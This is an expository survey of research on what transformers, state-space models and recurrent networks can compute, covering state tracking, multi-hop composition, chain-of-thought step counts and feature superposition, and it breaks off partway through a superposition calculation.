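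In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) developed this into a theory of shortcuts, which they define as solutions whose depth grows more slowly than the input's length. They studied finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read an input. If an automaton's updates are solvable, a transformer can simulate it with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the input's length. However, the network may have to be extremely wide, and its MLPs have to grow with the input's length to find remainders of larger counts.

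For every other automaton, including one that tracks five items, depth of order log n is enough. The transformer combines the updates instead of following the state. With eight shuffles, the first round combines shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, which leaves four rearrangements. The second round leaves two, and the third leaves one, which the network applies to the starting arrangement. Combining 100 shuffles takes seven rounds, and combining 1,000 takes ten.

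Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens and providing the correct state after every token during training. For every automaton, including those for rearrangements of five items, the best of 20 runs scored above 99%. This is compatible with the TC⁰ argument, because 16 layers are more than enough for seven rounds of combining. But it is not clear that the networks used this method, because Liu and colleagues didn't fully reverse-engineer them. Training was also unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued.

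The labels probably explain much of why the network learned parity when other transformers failed to fit even 8 bits. They give the parity of the first bit, the first two bits and so on, so every sequence contains easy cases as well as hard ones.

The shortcuts that transformers learned were brittle. Liu and colleagues trained them on parity with equal chances of 0 and 1, then tested them on sequences with a different proportion of ones. Accuracy fell, most of all on sequences whose number of ones had been rare in training. This is what we'd expect if the network counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, and randomly shifting the position codes during training only partly fixed this. An LSTM, which can reuse the same update at each step, stayed perfect in both tests. It also learned to track five items when most of the intermediate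 states were missing from the training labels, while the transformers often failed. Transformers can avoid these problems if they write out each state and read it back.

### Remembering one bit

Transformers also make mistakes on a state-tracking task that needs almost no depth. In the flip-flop task, the input is a list of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read the stored bit. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1. A recurrence can keep the stored bit by multiplying it by 1, and replace it by multiplying it by 0 and adding the new bit, so it doesn't need negative multipliers. A transformer only needs a head that finds the latest write instruction.

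*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) trained networks on sequences of 512 tokens in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on sequences that were possible but rare in the training data. The transformers had "a long, irregular tail of errors", both on sequences with few writes and reads and on sequences with many. Language models with around 10 billion parameters could do the task from examples in the prompt, but not reliably.

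Softmax attention could plausibly make both kinds of error. When writes are rare, a head must keep its weight on one distant token while hundreds of others each take a small share. When writes are frequent, it must give the latest write more weight than others that look the same and are only slightly further away. These failures are not caused by the limits of TC⁰.

### State-space models have the same limit

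Because state-space models are recurrent, researchers had hoped they would track a state as well as older recurrent networks. Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, are no better than transformers in this respect. If we write out all the steps of the recurrence, the state becomes

hᵢ = Σⱼ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼxⱼ

A circuit can therefore compute every state at once if it can find the products of the A matrices. In S4, A is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so each product is a list of ordinary multiplications. TC⁰ circuits can compute both kinds of product, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the calculation in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither design can track five items in sequences of every length. An earlier proof that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent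 network assumed an unlimited number of layers.

To test this, Merrill and colleagues trained networks to combine updates from three sets of 60 updates each. The first set is addition modulo 60, which commutes. The second doesn't commute but is solvable. The third is A₅, the set of rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps, which isn't solvable. They gave the networks a label at every position and recorded the smallest number of layers a network needed to get more than 90% of whole sequences right.

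An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer for all three sets, however long the sequence. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both sets that don't commute. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than transformers and often needed fewer.

The TC⁰ argument can explain the result for A₅ but not for the solvable set, which TC⁰ circuits can track. Merrill and colleagues suggest that either these architectures can't represent the solution or training doesn't find it. For transformers, Liu and colleagues' construction covers solvable sets, although it may need a very large network. Training or size therefore seems a more likely obstacle than a strict limit.

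### Letting a linear update swap two entries

Applying a nonlinear function at every step gives the state-space model the power of an ordinary recurrent network, but makes the steps hard to compute in parallel. Merrill and colleagues therefore tried keeping the update linear and letting every entry of A depend on the current token. The matrix for a shuffle can then be the permutation matrix that performs it. One layer learned A₅ at every length, and a computer can still multiply the matrices in parallel by combining them in pairs. But using a full matrix for every token takes a lot of computation when the state is large, so later work has looked for updates that need less.

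One change is to allow negative multipliers. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) replaces each of Mamba's multipliers s with 2s − 1, so that they range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. This takes no extra compute and allows the recurrence for parity. But Mamba's updates are still diagonal, so one layer can't follow the cups.

The corresponding change does more for DeltaNet, which multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a key of length 1. As *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains, this matrix multiplies one direction by 1 − β and leaves the others unchanged. These factors are its eigenvalues. Suppose the state has two rows and k is (1, −1)/√2. The matrix is then

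[½ ½; ½ ½] if β = 1

[0 1; 1 0] if β = 2

The first matrix replaces both rows with their average, so they can no longer be told apart. The second swaps them. DeltaNet normally keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can average but not swap. *DeltaProduct* (2025) reports that doubling the range of β lets a single layer track parity and any sequence of updates that each swap at most two items.

However, some rearrangements take more than one swap. Moving everyone in a ring of five people one seat to the left takes four. *DeltaProduct* therefore applies several delta-rule updates for each token. Four updates are enough for any rearrangement of five items.

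Mamba-3, a newer state-space model, instead uses complex numbers, which can rotate part of the state like the hand of a clock. For example, rotating it a tenth of a turn for each unit added keeps a running sum modulo 10. These rotations commute, so by the earlier argument they can't follow the cups in one layer. To get updates that don't commute, Fujii and Yamakita have proposed adding input-dependent low-rank updates to Mamba-3.

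*Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) divides the state into small blocks and lets the entries within each block mix freely. A block of five entries can hold a complete shuffle of five items. With this block size, a network of about 200,000 parameters learned to track all rearrangements of five items, as an LSTM did. Another design in the paper, which mixed each entry only with its own past values, failed even though its updates could have negative and complex eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are therefore not enough, and it also matters which entries can mix.

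Their comparison also shows that a model whose update can express a solution may still need a great deal of data to learn it. DeltaNet with the wider range scored 100% on three items after training on 10,000 examples, but only 50.7% on four items after training on 50,000. DeltaProduct with four updates per token failed on five items after training on 100,000 examples, but succeeded when Dubinin and colleagues trained it on about as much data as its designers had used.

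### Tasklets

Most of these comparisons involve only a few designs and one kind of task. Tasklets, a benchmark by Zuhri and colleagues, tests 24 architectures on recall, state tracking and 11 other tasks, using the same training set-up throughout. It includes four versions of softmax attention, six delta-rule networks, ten networks it classes as diagonal, two nonlinear recurrent networks and two hybrids.

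| Ability | Tasks | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Several queries; distractors; keys of several tokens | Attention did best, with some delta-rule networks close behind |
| Copying | Forwards; backwards; skipping distractors | Attention and several delta-rule networks did best |
| Memorisation | 10,000 fixed pairs | Almost all did well |
| Counting | Counting tokens; sorting them by frequency | Hard for nearly all |
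| Stacks | One stack; four stacks | Most did well with one, while results with four varied |
| Formal languages | Balanced brackets; equal blocks of a, b and c; flip-flop | Most did well |
| State tracking | Running sum modulo 10; A₅ | Nonlinear recurrent networks did best, while attention and linear networks scored near zero |

The models had roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters, and most had two layers of width 64. Each trained on 100,000 examples per task and was tested on 3,000. Zuhri and colleagues counted a task as solved at 90% accuracy.

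The rankings on recall and state tracking are almost opposite. The two nonlinear recurrent networks, the LSTM and the similar GRU, were clearly ahead on state tracking but did poorly on recall. Attention gives direct access to earlier tokens, which helps with recall but doesn't provide an update that the network can repeat. The linear networks omit the nonlinear update so that they can train in parallel, and none of them tracked state well on these tests.

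However, the linear networks didn't all have the settings that make state tracking possible. Zuhri and colleagues say that they ran Gated DeltaProduct, a version of DeltaProduct with a forget gate, without negative eigenvalues. It applied two updates per token, which could have been enough for A₅ if negative eigenvalues had been allowed, because the rearrangements in A₅ correspond to the rotations of an icosahedron, and two reflections can make any rotation. Zuhri and colleagues don't say whether they allowed negative eigenvalues in DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and a related design called KDA, and they didn't test Mamba-3. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the repairs work.

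PaTH attention, one of the attention variants, changes its query-key scores with the same kind of matrix as DeltaNet and has the wider range, with β going up to 2. The attention models still scored near zero on state tracking, so the wider range may not be enough with this amount of training.

The scoring also affects the results, because each state-tracking sequence has 128 tokens and one wrong state makes the whole sequence count as wrong. A network that was right 99% of the time at each position, with independent errors, would get only 28% of sequences right. A score near zero could also come from a network that tracks the first 30 tokens perfectly and then fails. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether a network has learned the rule, but it can't distinguish a near miss from complete failure.

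Zuhri and colleagues score memorisation, stacks and flip-flop differently, by averaging over individual tokens. A network can therefore count as solving flip-flop even if it makes the sporadic errors that the task was designed to detect.

### How much data a running state takes

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many training examples a network needs to track a state at the lengths it was trained on. They looked for the smallest number with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded, using three learning rates with five seeds each. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

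The main task was addition modulo m, which is parity when m = 2. They compared a six-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer linear network whose full update matrix depends on the token. The labels gave only the final answer, the running totals written out after the whole input, or the running total at each input token. For parity with lengths from 2 to 20, the smallest training sets were:

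| Network | Final answer only | Totals after the input | Total at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Not learned | 744 | About 2,000 |
| LSTM | 64 | About 13,400 | 2 |
| Linear, full matrix | 38 | Not learned | 2 |

Two examples can be enough for a recurrent network to learn parity because there are only four combinations of the current parity and the next bit, and a single long sequence with a label at every token can contain each of them many times. The network uses the same update at every position, so it has little else to learn.

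The transformer did better when it wrote the totals after the input than when it gave a total at each token, because it could read earlier totals back. The difference grew with the modulus. For addition modulo 5 at the same lengths, it needed about 1,700 examples with totals after the input and 2 million with a total at each token. The recurrent networks did worse with totals after the input, probably because they first had to store the whole input in a fixed-size state.

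Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether learning one length helps with another. They added up the examples that separate networks needed for each length from 2 to 10, and divided this by the number that one network needed for all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that learning some lengths helps the network learn others. For addition modulo 5, the recurrent networks scored well above 1, except when they had to write the totals after the input. Transformers scored about 1 or less with every kind of label. With written totals they scored 0.28, so learning the lengths together took more than three times as many examples as learning them separately. With the other two kinds of label, Mamba scored slightly higher than the transformer but far lower than the recurrent networks. The pattern was similar for rearrangements of five items.

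The networks that shared more also tended to work on longer inputs. When Ebrahimi and colleagues doubled the length, the LSTM trained on evenly mixed lengths with a total at each token scored at least 0.98 for every modulus, on a scale where 0 is chance. No transformer scored above 0.04. The position encoding may explain part of this failure. The transformer followed the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, so it had no trained vectors for positions beyond the training length. But this can't explain why the transformer needed so much data at lengths it was trained on.

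## Chaining steps, in layers or in written output

A network that tracks shuffled cups gets each update from the next token, but in a chain of lookups, each lookup after the first depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose a text lists who manages whom and ends with the question "Who is the manager of Ann's manager?" The network has to find Ann's manager, Bo, and then search the text again for Bo's manager. Using the result of one lookup as the key for the next is called composition.

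*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer of attention can't reliably compose two functions when they have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. A transformer can chain more steps by using more layers, or by writing down each result and reading it back.

### Eight hops in three rounds

Suppose nine items form the chain of pointers A → F → C → H → B → E → G → D → I, and I points to itself. The network receives the pointers in alphabetical order and has to find the item eight hops from A.

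A transformer could follow one hop per layer. The position that holds A would learn F, then C, then H, and reach I after eight lookups. Pointer doubling is faster, because every position does a lookup in every round:

| Item | 1st successor (input) | 2nd, after round 1 | 4th, after round 2 | 8th, after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | C | B | I |
| B | E | G | I | I |
| C | H | B | G | I |
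| D | I | I | I | I |
| E | G | D | I | I |
| F | C | H | E | I |
| G | D | I | I | I |
| H | B | E | D | I |
| I | I | I | I | I |

In round 1, A's position looks up F and finds that F points to C, so C is two hops from A. In round 2, it looks up C, whose entry now holds B, two hops past C, so B is four hops from A. In round 3, it looks up B and finds I, which is four hops from B and eight from A.

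Ten rounds of doubling are enough for 1,024 hops. Other distances combine several entries, such as 11 = 8 + 2 + 1. With nine positions, doubling uses 27 lookups to answer a question that needs only eight. But a transformer runs attention at every position in every layer anyway, so the extra lookups add no computation.

### How many layers k hops need

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a version of this task, called k-hop induction, in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. The network finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this from there. In b a e b c a b e b d e a, the first hop goes from the last a to the b after the previous a. The second hop goes from that b to the c after the previous b, so the answer after two hops is c.

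A transformer can be constructed to solve the k-hop task with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the input. Eight hops need five layers, which matches two for the ordinary induction step and three for doubling the number of hops from one to eight. Following one hop per layer would take nine layers.

Their proof that depth of order log k is also necessary rests on a conjecture about a model of distributed computing in which many machines exchange messages in rounds, each with far too little memory for the whole input. The conjecture is that these machines need on the order of log N rounds to tell a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. Sanford and colleagues showed that the machines can simulate each layer of a transformer in a fixed number of rounds, so a much shallower transformer for k-hop induction would let them distinguish the cycles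 faster than the conjecture allows. The result covers transformers whose width times number of heads grows more slowly than k, on inputs where k grows as a power of N.

Recurrent networks can't use doubling, because a position can't look back at what earlier positions have computed. Without relying on the conjecture, Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs at least k layers or a width of order N/k⁶, and they proved a similar bound for attention without the softmax. These bounds are weak for inputs of ordinary length, since k⁶ is already about 262,000 at k = 8. The bounds also require a large alphabet, because with only a few letters a recurrent network could store where the chain from each letter leads.

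Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved, without relying on any conjecture, a limit on multi-layer transformers. Their task composes L functions, which the prompt gives as tables. Each lookup after the first needs both the previous result and an extra key, and the extra keys all come at the end of the prompt. Doubling requires positions in the tables to compute in advance where the chain will go next, but the causal mask prevents them from attending to the keys they would need.

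A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve this task with a size that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the length of the prompt. With L layers, its size must grow as a power of n. An encoder, which is a transformer without the causal mask, needs only about log L layers, since every position can see the extra keys. Because the proof relies on the mask, it avoids the open problem in circuit complexity that Hahn had pointed out for encoders.

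The power of n is tiny, though. For L layers, the theorem rules out networks in which the number of heads, the entries per head and the bits per entry multiply to at most n^(1/2^(4L)), which is n^(1/256) for two layers. A single head with 64 entries of 16 bits has a product of 1,024, so the theorem excludes it only when the prompt has more than about 10⁷⁷⁰ tokens. The theorem shows that an extra layer can enormously reduce the width needed on long enough inputs, but it doesn't show this for input lengths anyone uses.

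### Why training has trouble with chains

Suppose a network in training already has a head that finds Ann's manager. That head hardly improves the network's answers until a later head uses its result as a key, and the later head is useless until an earlier one supplies the right key. The gradient therefore does little to train either head while the other is missing. This fits the plateau and sudden drop in the loss that Gonon and colleagues saw with ordinary induction.

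A simplified calculation suggests why longer chains are worse. Let s₁, …, sₖ be the strengths of k lookups, and suppose the network's output is their product and the target is 1. With the loss (1 − s₁s₂…sₖ)², the gradient for s₁ has size

2 (1 − s₁s₂…sₖ) · s₂s₃…sₖ

If every strength starts at 0.1, this is about 0.2 for two lookups and 0.0000002 for eight. Real networks don't follow this formula, but they can have the same problem.

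Shorter chains in the training data should help, because they make the first lookups useful by themselves. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of 0 to 16 hops, and each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the models could learn.

### One cycle or two

Many tasks have shortcuts, which make it easy to overestimate how well a network composes steps. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to predict whether one vertex of a random graph could be reached from another. With 24 vertices and 24 edges, accuracy passed 80% after about 2,000 training steps, but the networks seemed to be guessing from clues such as how many edges each vertex had.

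Abbe and colleagues therefore designed the cycle task, in which every vertex has the same number of edges. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n vertices and names two of the vertices, and the network must output whether a path connects them. In half the cases, the graph is one cycle of length 2n and the two named vertices are n steps apart. In the other half, it is two cycles of length n, with one of the named vertices in each.

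A set of n − 1 edges gives no information about the answer, because it looks the same in both cases. Only n or more edges can show that a short cycle closes or that a path joins the two vertices, and the network has to look at the right ones. If the graph has two cycles and the list is in random order, the chance that n fixed places in the list contain a whole cycle is 1 in 1,716 for n = 7 and about 1 in 1.35 million for n = 12.

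Abbe and colleagues generalise this into a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a histogram of all the tokens, give a usable amount of information about the answer. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set S of positions for which

I(X_S, H; Y) ≥ n^(−c)

for some constant c, where X_S are the tokens at those positions, H is the histogram, Y is the answer and I is mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another). The cycle task has a globality of at least n.

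They conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently do better than chance exactly when the globality stays constant as inputs grow. If so, training on the cycle task should fail at large n regardless of the network's size. In their experiments, the number of training steps rose roughly exponentially with n for transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters. The smallest model failed at n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 steps, each on 512 new examples. Representation is probably not the obstacle, since Sanford and colleagues' construction can find the connected parts of such a graph with depth of order log n.

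The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It applies to a variant with either one long cycle or three short ones, and to transformers that have no causal mask and whose gradients are averaged over all possible inputs. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still calls the general claim a conjecture.

High globality seems to be a good warning sign, but low globality doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Parity over all the bits has the lowest possible globality, because the histogram alone determines the answer. Yet Altabaa and colleagues' transformers couldn't learn it even at 8 bits, and Hahn and Rofin's sharp minima are a reason to expect trouble on long inputs.

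### Writing the steps down

A model can avoid a long internal chain by writing intermediate results, which is called a chain of thought or a scratchpad. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes the running parities:

| Step | Parity so far | Next bit | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last parity is 1, so the number of ones is odd. Each step needs only two known bits, however long the input is. For each bit, a head can put nearly all its weight on that bit, and an MLP only has to handle the four combinations of the two. The model writes the result as a token, which enters the first layer at the next position, so every written token gives the model another full pass through its layers.

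Written steps also change what the network has to learn in training. Abbe and colleagues show that the globality of parity with written steps is 2. If the training data contain the correct steps, the network can learn each one as a small labelled problem instead of discovering the whole chain from the final answer. This fits the experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues, in which transformers learned parity from written totals but not from final answers alone. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* gives a theoretical bound on learning full parity that is far more favourable with written steps than without.

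A model can also solve the cycle task by writing out steps. It starts at one of the two named vertices and writes each vertex it reaches until it gets to the other or returns to the start. This lowers the globality to 3, and Abbe and colleagues' transformers learned the task easily.

However, a model may learn the right steps without learning to repeat them more times than it did in training. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on graphs with 24 edges in which the written path had 6 steps, then tested them on graphs of the same size that needed 12. The models were perfect on the 6-step problems but failed on the 12-step ones. Generalisation improved when each step was computed from only the question and the previous state, with positions renumbered as if the chain had just begun. With this change, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could solve parities of 50 to 55 bits.

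Extra tokens help much less if the model isn't shown what to write. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for their variant of the cycle task, a scratchpad trained only through the final answer doesn't overcome the barrier. The theorem assumes random starting weights, so it doesn't apply to a language model that has already learned useful steps from text.

### What more steps add in theory

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and log-precision numbers can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this changes with the number of steps the transformer writes before answering. With about log n steps for an input of length n, it can solve only problems that a computer can solve with memory of order log n, which may not be much more than TC⁰. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can simulate any finite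 automaton, including one that tracks the order of five items as they are shuffled.

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts that a transformer that writes out polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. These are the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n. The transformer can't go beyond P this way, because each written token takes only a polynomial amount of computation.

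The proof uses the written tokens to simulate a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks for the last time the head was there and reads what the machine wrote. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that attention only averages the moves, so the construction needs a trick with layer normalisation to recover the position.

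*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using circuits. With T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits per entry and a width of order log n can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Without written steps, it can't even solve every problem in TC⁰. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on combining rearrangements and evaluating circuits, especially for networks with few layers.

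Even a slight increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that n^1.01 steps can solve some problems that n steps can't. Earlier simulations already implied this for n⁹ steps compared with n. Suppose n^1.01 steps were no better than n. Padding inputs with blanks makes them longer, so the same number of steps is a smaller power of the input's length. Repeatedly applying the supposed equality to padded inputs extends it to higher powers, until n⁹ steps are no better than n, which contradicts the earlier result. The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify a familiar one.

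All these theorems concern what some setting of the weights can do. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly leave open whether training would find it.

### How few steps are enough?

Writing one parity per bit is slow, but Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that a chain that grows more slowly than the input can't compute parity if every head attends only to its highest-scoring position. Their proof extends Hahn's argument about hard attention. They fix some input bits so that each vector depends on only a limited number of the others, then fix a few more to determine each written token. With so few tokens, this determines the answer while most of the bits are still free, which can't happen for parity because it depends on every bit.

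They applied the method to four tasks:

| Task | Steps needed, at least in the order of | Steps known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Product of two N-bit numbers | N | N log N |
| Path in a graph with E edges and V vertices | E log V | E log V |

The method for multiplication uses a Fourier transform and is much shorter than long multiplication, which takes about N² steps.

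Softmax attention may not need so many written steps, since Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer computes parity with none. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any realistic transformer could learn a much shorter chain for these tasks, but their experiments give some reason to doubt it. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th running parity in the written output. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. Replacing the parities with meaningless dots, which gives the model more computation but no intermediate results, helped much less.

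*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) derives lower bounds on the number of written steps from a model of limited communication. In this model, wherever the text is cut, the next token must be computed from the part after the cut, a fixed number of bits that summarise the part before it, and a fixed number of earlier tokens selected using the part after the cut. Under these limits, majority, finding a path in a graph, and finding two numbers that cancel a third modulo m all need a number of written steps at least proportional to the input length. In the paper's tests, the number of reasoning tokens that GPT-5.2 used also grew about linearly with input length.

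This model doesn't match every kind of difficulty. Parity is easy in it because one bit can summarise everything before the cut, while majority is hard because an exact count doesn't fit in a fixed number of bits. But small transformers learn majority more easily than parity.

For a pointer chain, the number of steps needed depends on the number of hops, not the length of the text. Written steps can be a poor substitute for layers here. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops unless it is very wide, whereas a deeper transformer can use doubling. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) arrives at a similar count by studying decision trees that guess each value in turn and need one correct guess per hop.

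### Recurrent networks with tools

A transformer can reread everything it has written, but what a recurrent network writes affects later steps only through its fixed-size state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proved that written steps therefore don't remove the memory limit of state-space models. As with copying, a long enough problem has more possible answers than a fixed-size state can distinguish, however much the model writes before answering. Adding two n-digit numbers, for example, has more than 10ⁿ possible answers.

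Their remedy is to let the model use external memory repeatedly. One tool call isn't enough, because its result would have to fit into the model's state. In the addition task, the model can create pointers into the text, move them one token left or right, and read the token under each. Its state then only has to hold information about the current step, such as the carry. Malach and colleagues proved that, for any computable task of this kind, a simple learning procedure with suitable training data can find a recurrent model that solves the task at every length, with as small an error as we like.

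In their experiments, Mamba and an LSTM trained on numbers of up to 5 digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Mamba also extrapolated from 10 digits to 1,000 when multiplying by a one-digit or two-digit number. A transformer trained on the same records of tool use didn't extrapolate. Without tools, or with a single tool call, there was little or no length generalisation. The results were weaker for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each added disk. The best of ten Mamba runs, trained on up to 8 disks, solved 49% of problems with 12 disks.

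The training data for the arithmetic tasks spelled out every thought and tool call, so these models didn't discover the algorithms themselves. The results show that a model with a small state can control a long calculation once it has learned the right steps.

Malach and colleagues also tested models on a less artificial task, repairing a program spread over several files. They fine-tuned a Mamba model and a Pythia transformer, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on about 100,000 records from each of three coding agents. The transformer did better on small programs when it imitated an agent based on a language model. On programs larger than those in training, Mamba did better if it had learned from agents that repeatedly edited and reran the code. It failed on large programs if it had learned to read all the files first and then write every change.

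### Do the limits on a single pass still matter?

Limits on what a network can do in one pass still matter, even if written steps let a transformer solve every problem in P and tools give a recurrent network as much memory as it needs. One reason is that the extra steps take computation. To find the parity of 1,000 bits by writing each running parity, a transformer makes 1,000 passes one after another. Each head compares about 500,000 pairs of positions while reading the input and about 1.5 million more while writing. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that when the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, attention's total computation grows at least with the square of that length.

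The limits also determine how much a model can do between written tokens. When Amiri and colleagues removed too many of the intermediate parities, the model had to combine several bits internally, and it failed. To write the next vertex of a path, a model still has to find the right edge in a single pass. A network that is bad at retrieval will therefore make mistakes even if its written method is correct.

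Some answers have to be given without written steps. If a user asks for only the name of the town where a certain book's author was born, the model has to identify the author and then the town before it writes its first token.

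## Storing more features than there are dimensions

To name the town where a book's author was born, a language model has to carry information about the book, the author and the town in its residual stream, along with everything else it represents at that position. Networks compiled by Tracr give each intermediate result its own entries in the residual stream vector. Language models have vectors with only thousands of entries, but they seem to represent far more things than that. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) mentions a study that found about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's researchers thought the real number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

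A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in Hebrew. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several more precise definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too broad, and counting only properties that people can understand would leave out those nobody has discovered yet. They preferred to count the properties that would reliably get their own neuron in a large enough network, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. They also assumed that each feature has a direction. The network's vector is then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

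Superposition means storing more features in a vector than it has dimensions. In n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. One example is the counting errors that Yehudai and colleagues traced to crowded token embeddings.

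### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

Elhage and colleagues built a toy problem in which a network must compress a list of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list. Each feature xᵢ is 0 most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ that stores feature i. Before the bias b and the ReLU, feature i's reading is the sum of xⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) over all features j, so any overlap between two directions causes interference. The loss is

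L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over the inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never reduces the total error, because interference adds at least as much error as storing the extra features removes. The ReLU changes this by turning negative readings into zeros. If two features have opposite directions and only one is active, the other's reading is negative and the ReLU removes the error completely.

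In one experiment, the network had 5 dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser (active less often), the network began to store less important features in opposite pairs. When the features were very sparse, even the most important ones shared dimensions with others.

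### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose five equally important features have to fit into two dimensions. We can place their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, each with length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.309. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference between neighbours.

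| Active features, each with value 1 | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network identifies it correctly but outputs 0.691 instead of 1. Making all five vectors about 1.2 times as long and lowering the bias to −0.447 would raise this output to 1 while keeping the neighbours at 0. The networks trained by Elhage and colleagues made a similar adjustment.

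When features 1 and 3 are active, each reduces the other's reading to 0.191, which the bias turns into 0. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, so the network outputs feature 2, which isn't active, and misses the two features that are. With all five active, the vectors cancel and the output is the same as for an empty input.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. Let each feature be active independently with probability p. At p = 0.05, about 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. At p = 0.5, about 81% of all inputs have two or more. We can compare the pentagon with a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average value, p, for the other three. If active features always have the value 1, the expected squared errors, summed over the five features, are:

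| Probability that a feature is active | Pentagon | Two features stored perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.75 |

When each feature is active with a small probability p, the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p, while the chance that two given features are both active is p². Making features ten times rarer therefore makes this overlap a hundred times rarer, so superposition adds little error when features are sparse but fails when they are dense.

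### Sudden changes in the best arrangement

The best arrangement can change abruptly as features become sparser. Suppose two features share one dimension, and the second has importance I compared with 1 for the first. If the network stores them in opposite directions, it makes an error only when both are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, and the average cost is

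p²(1 + I)/6

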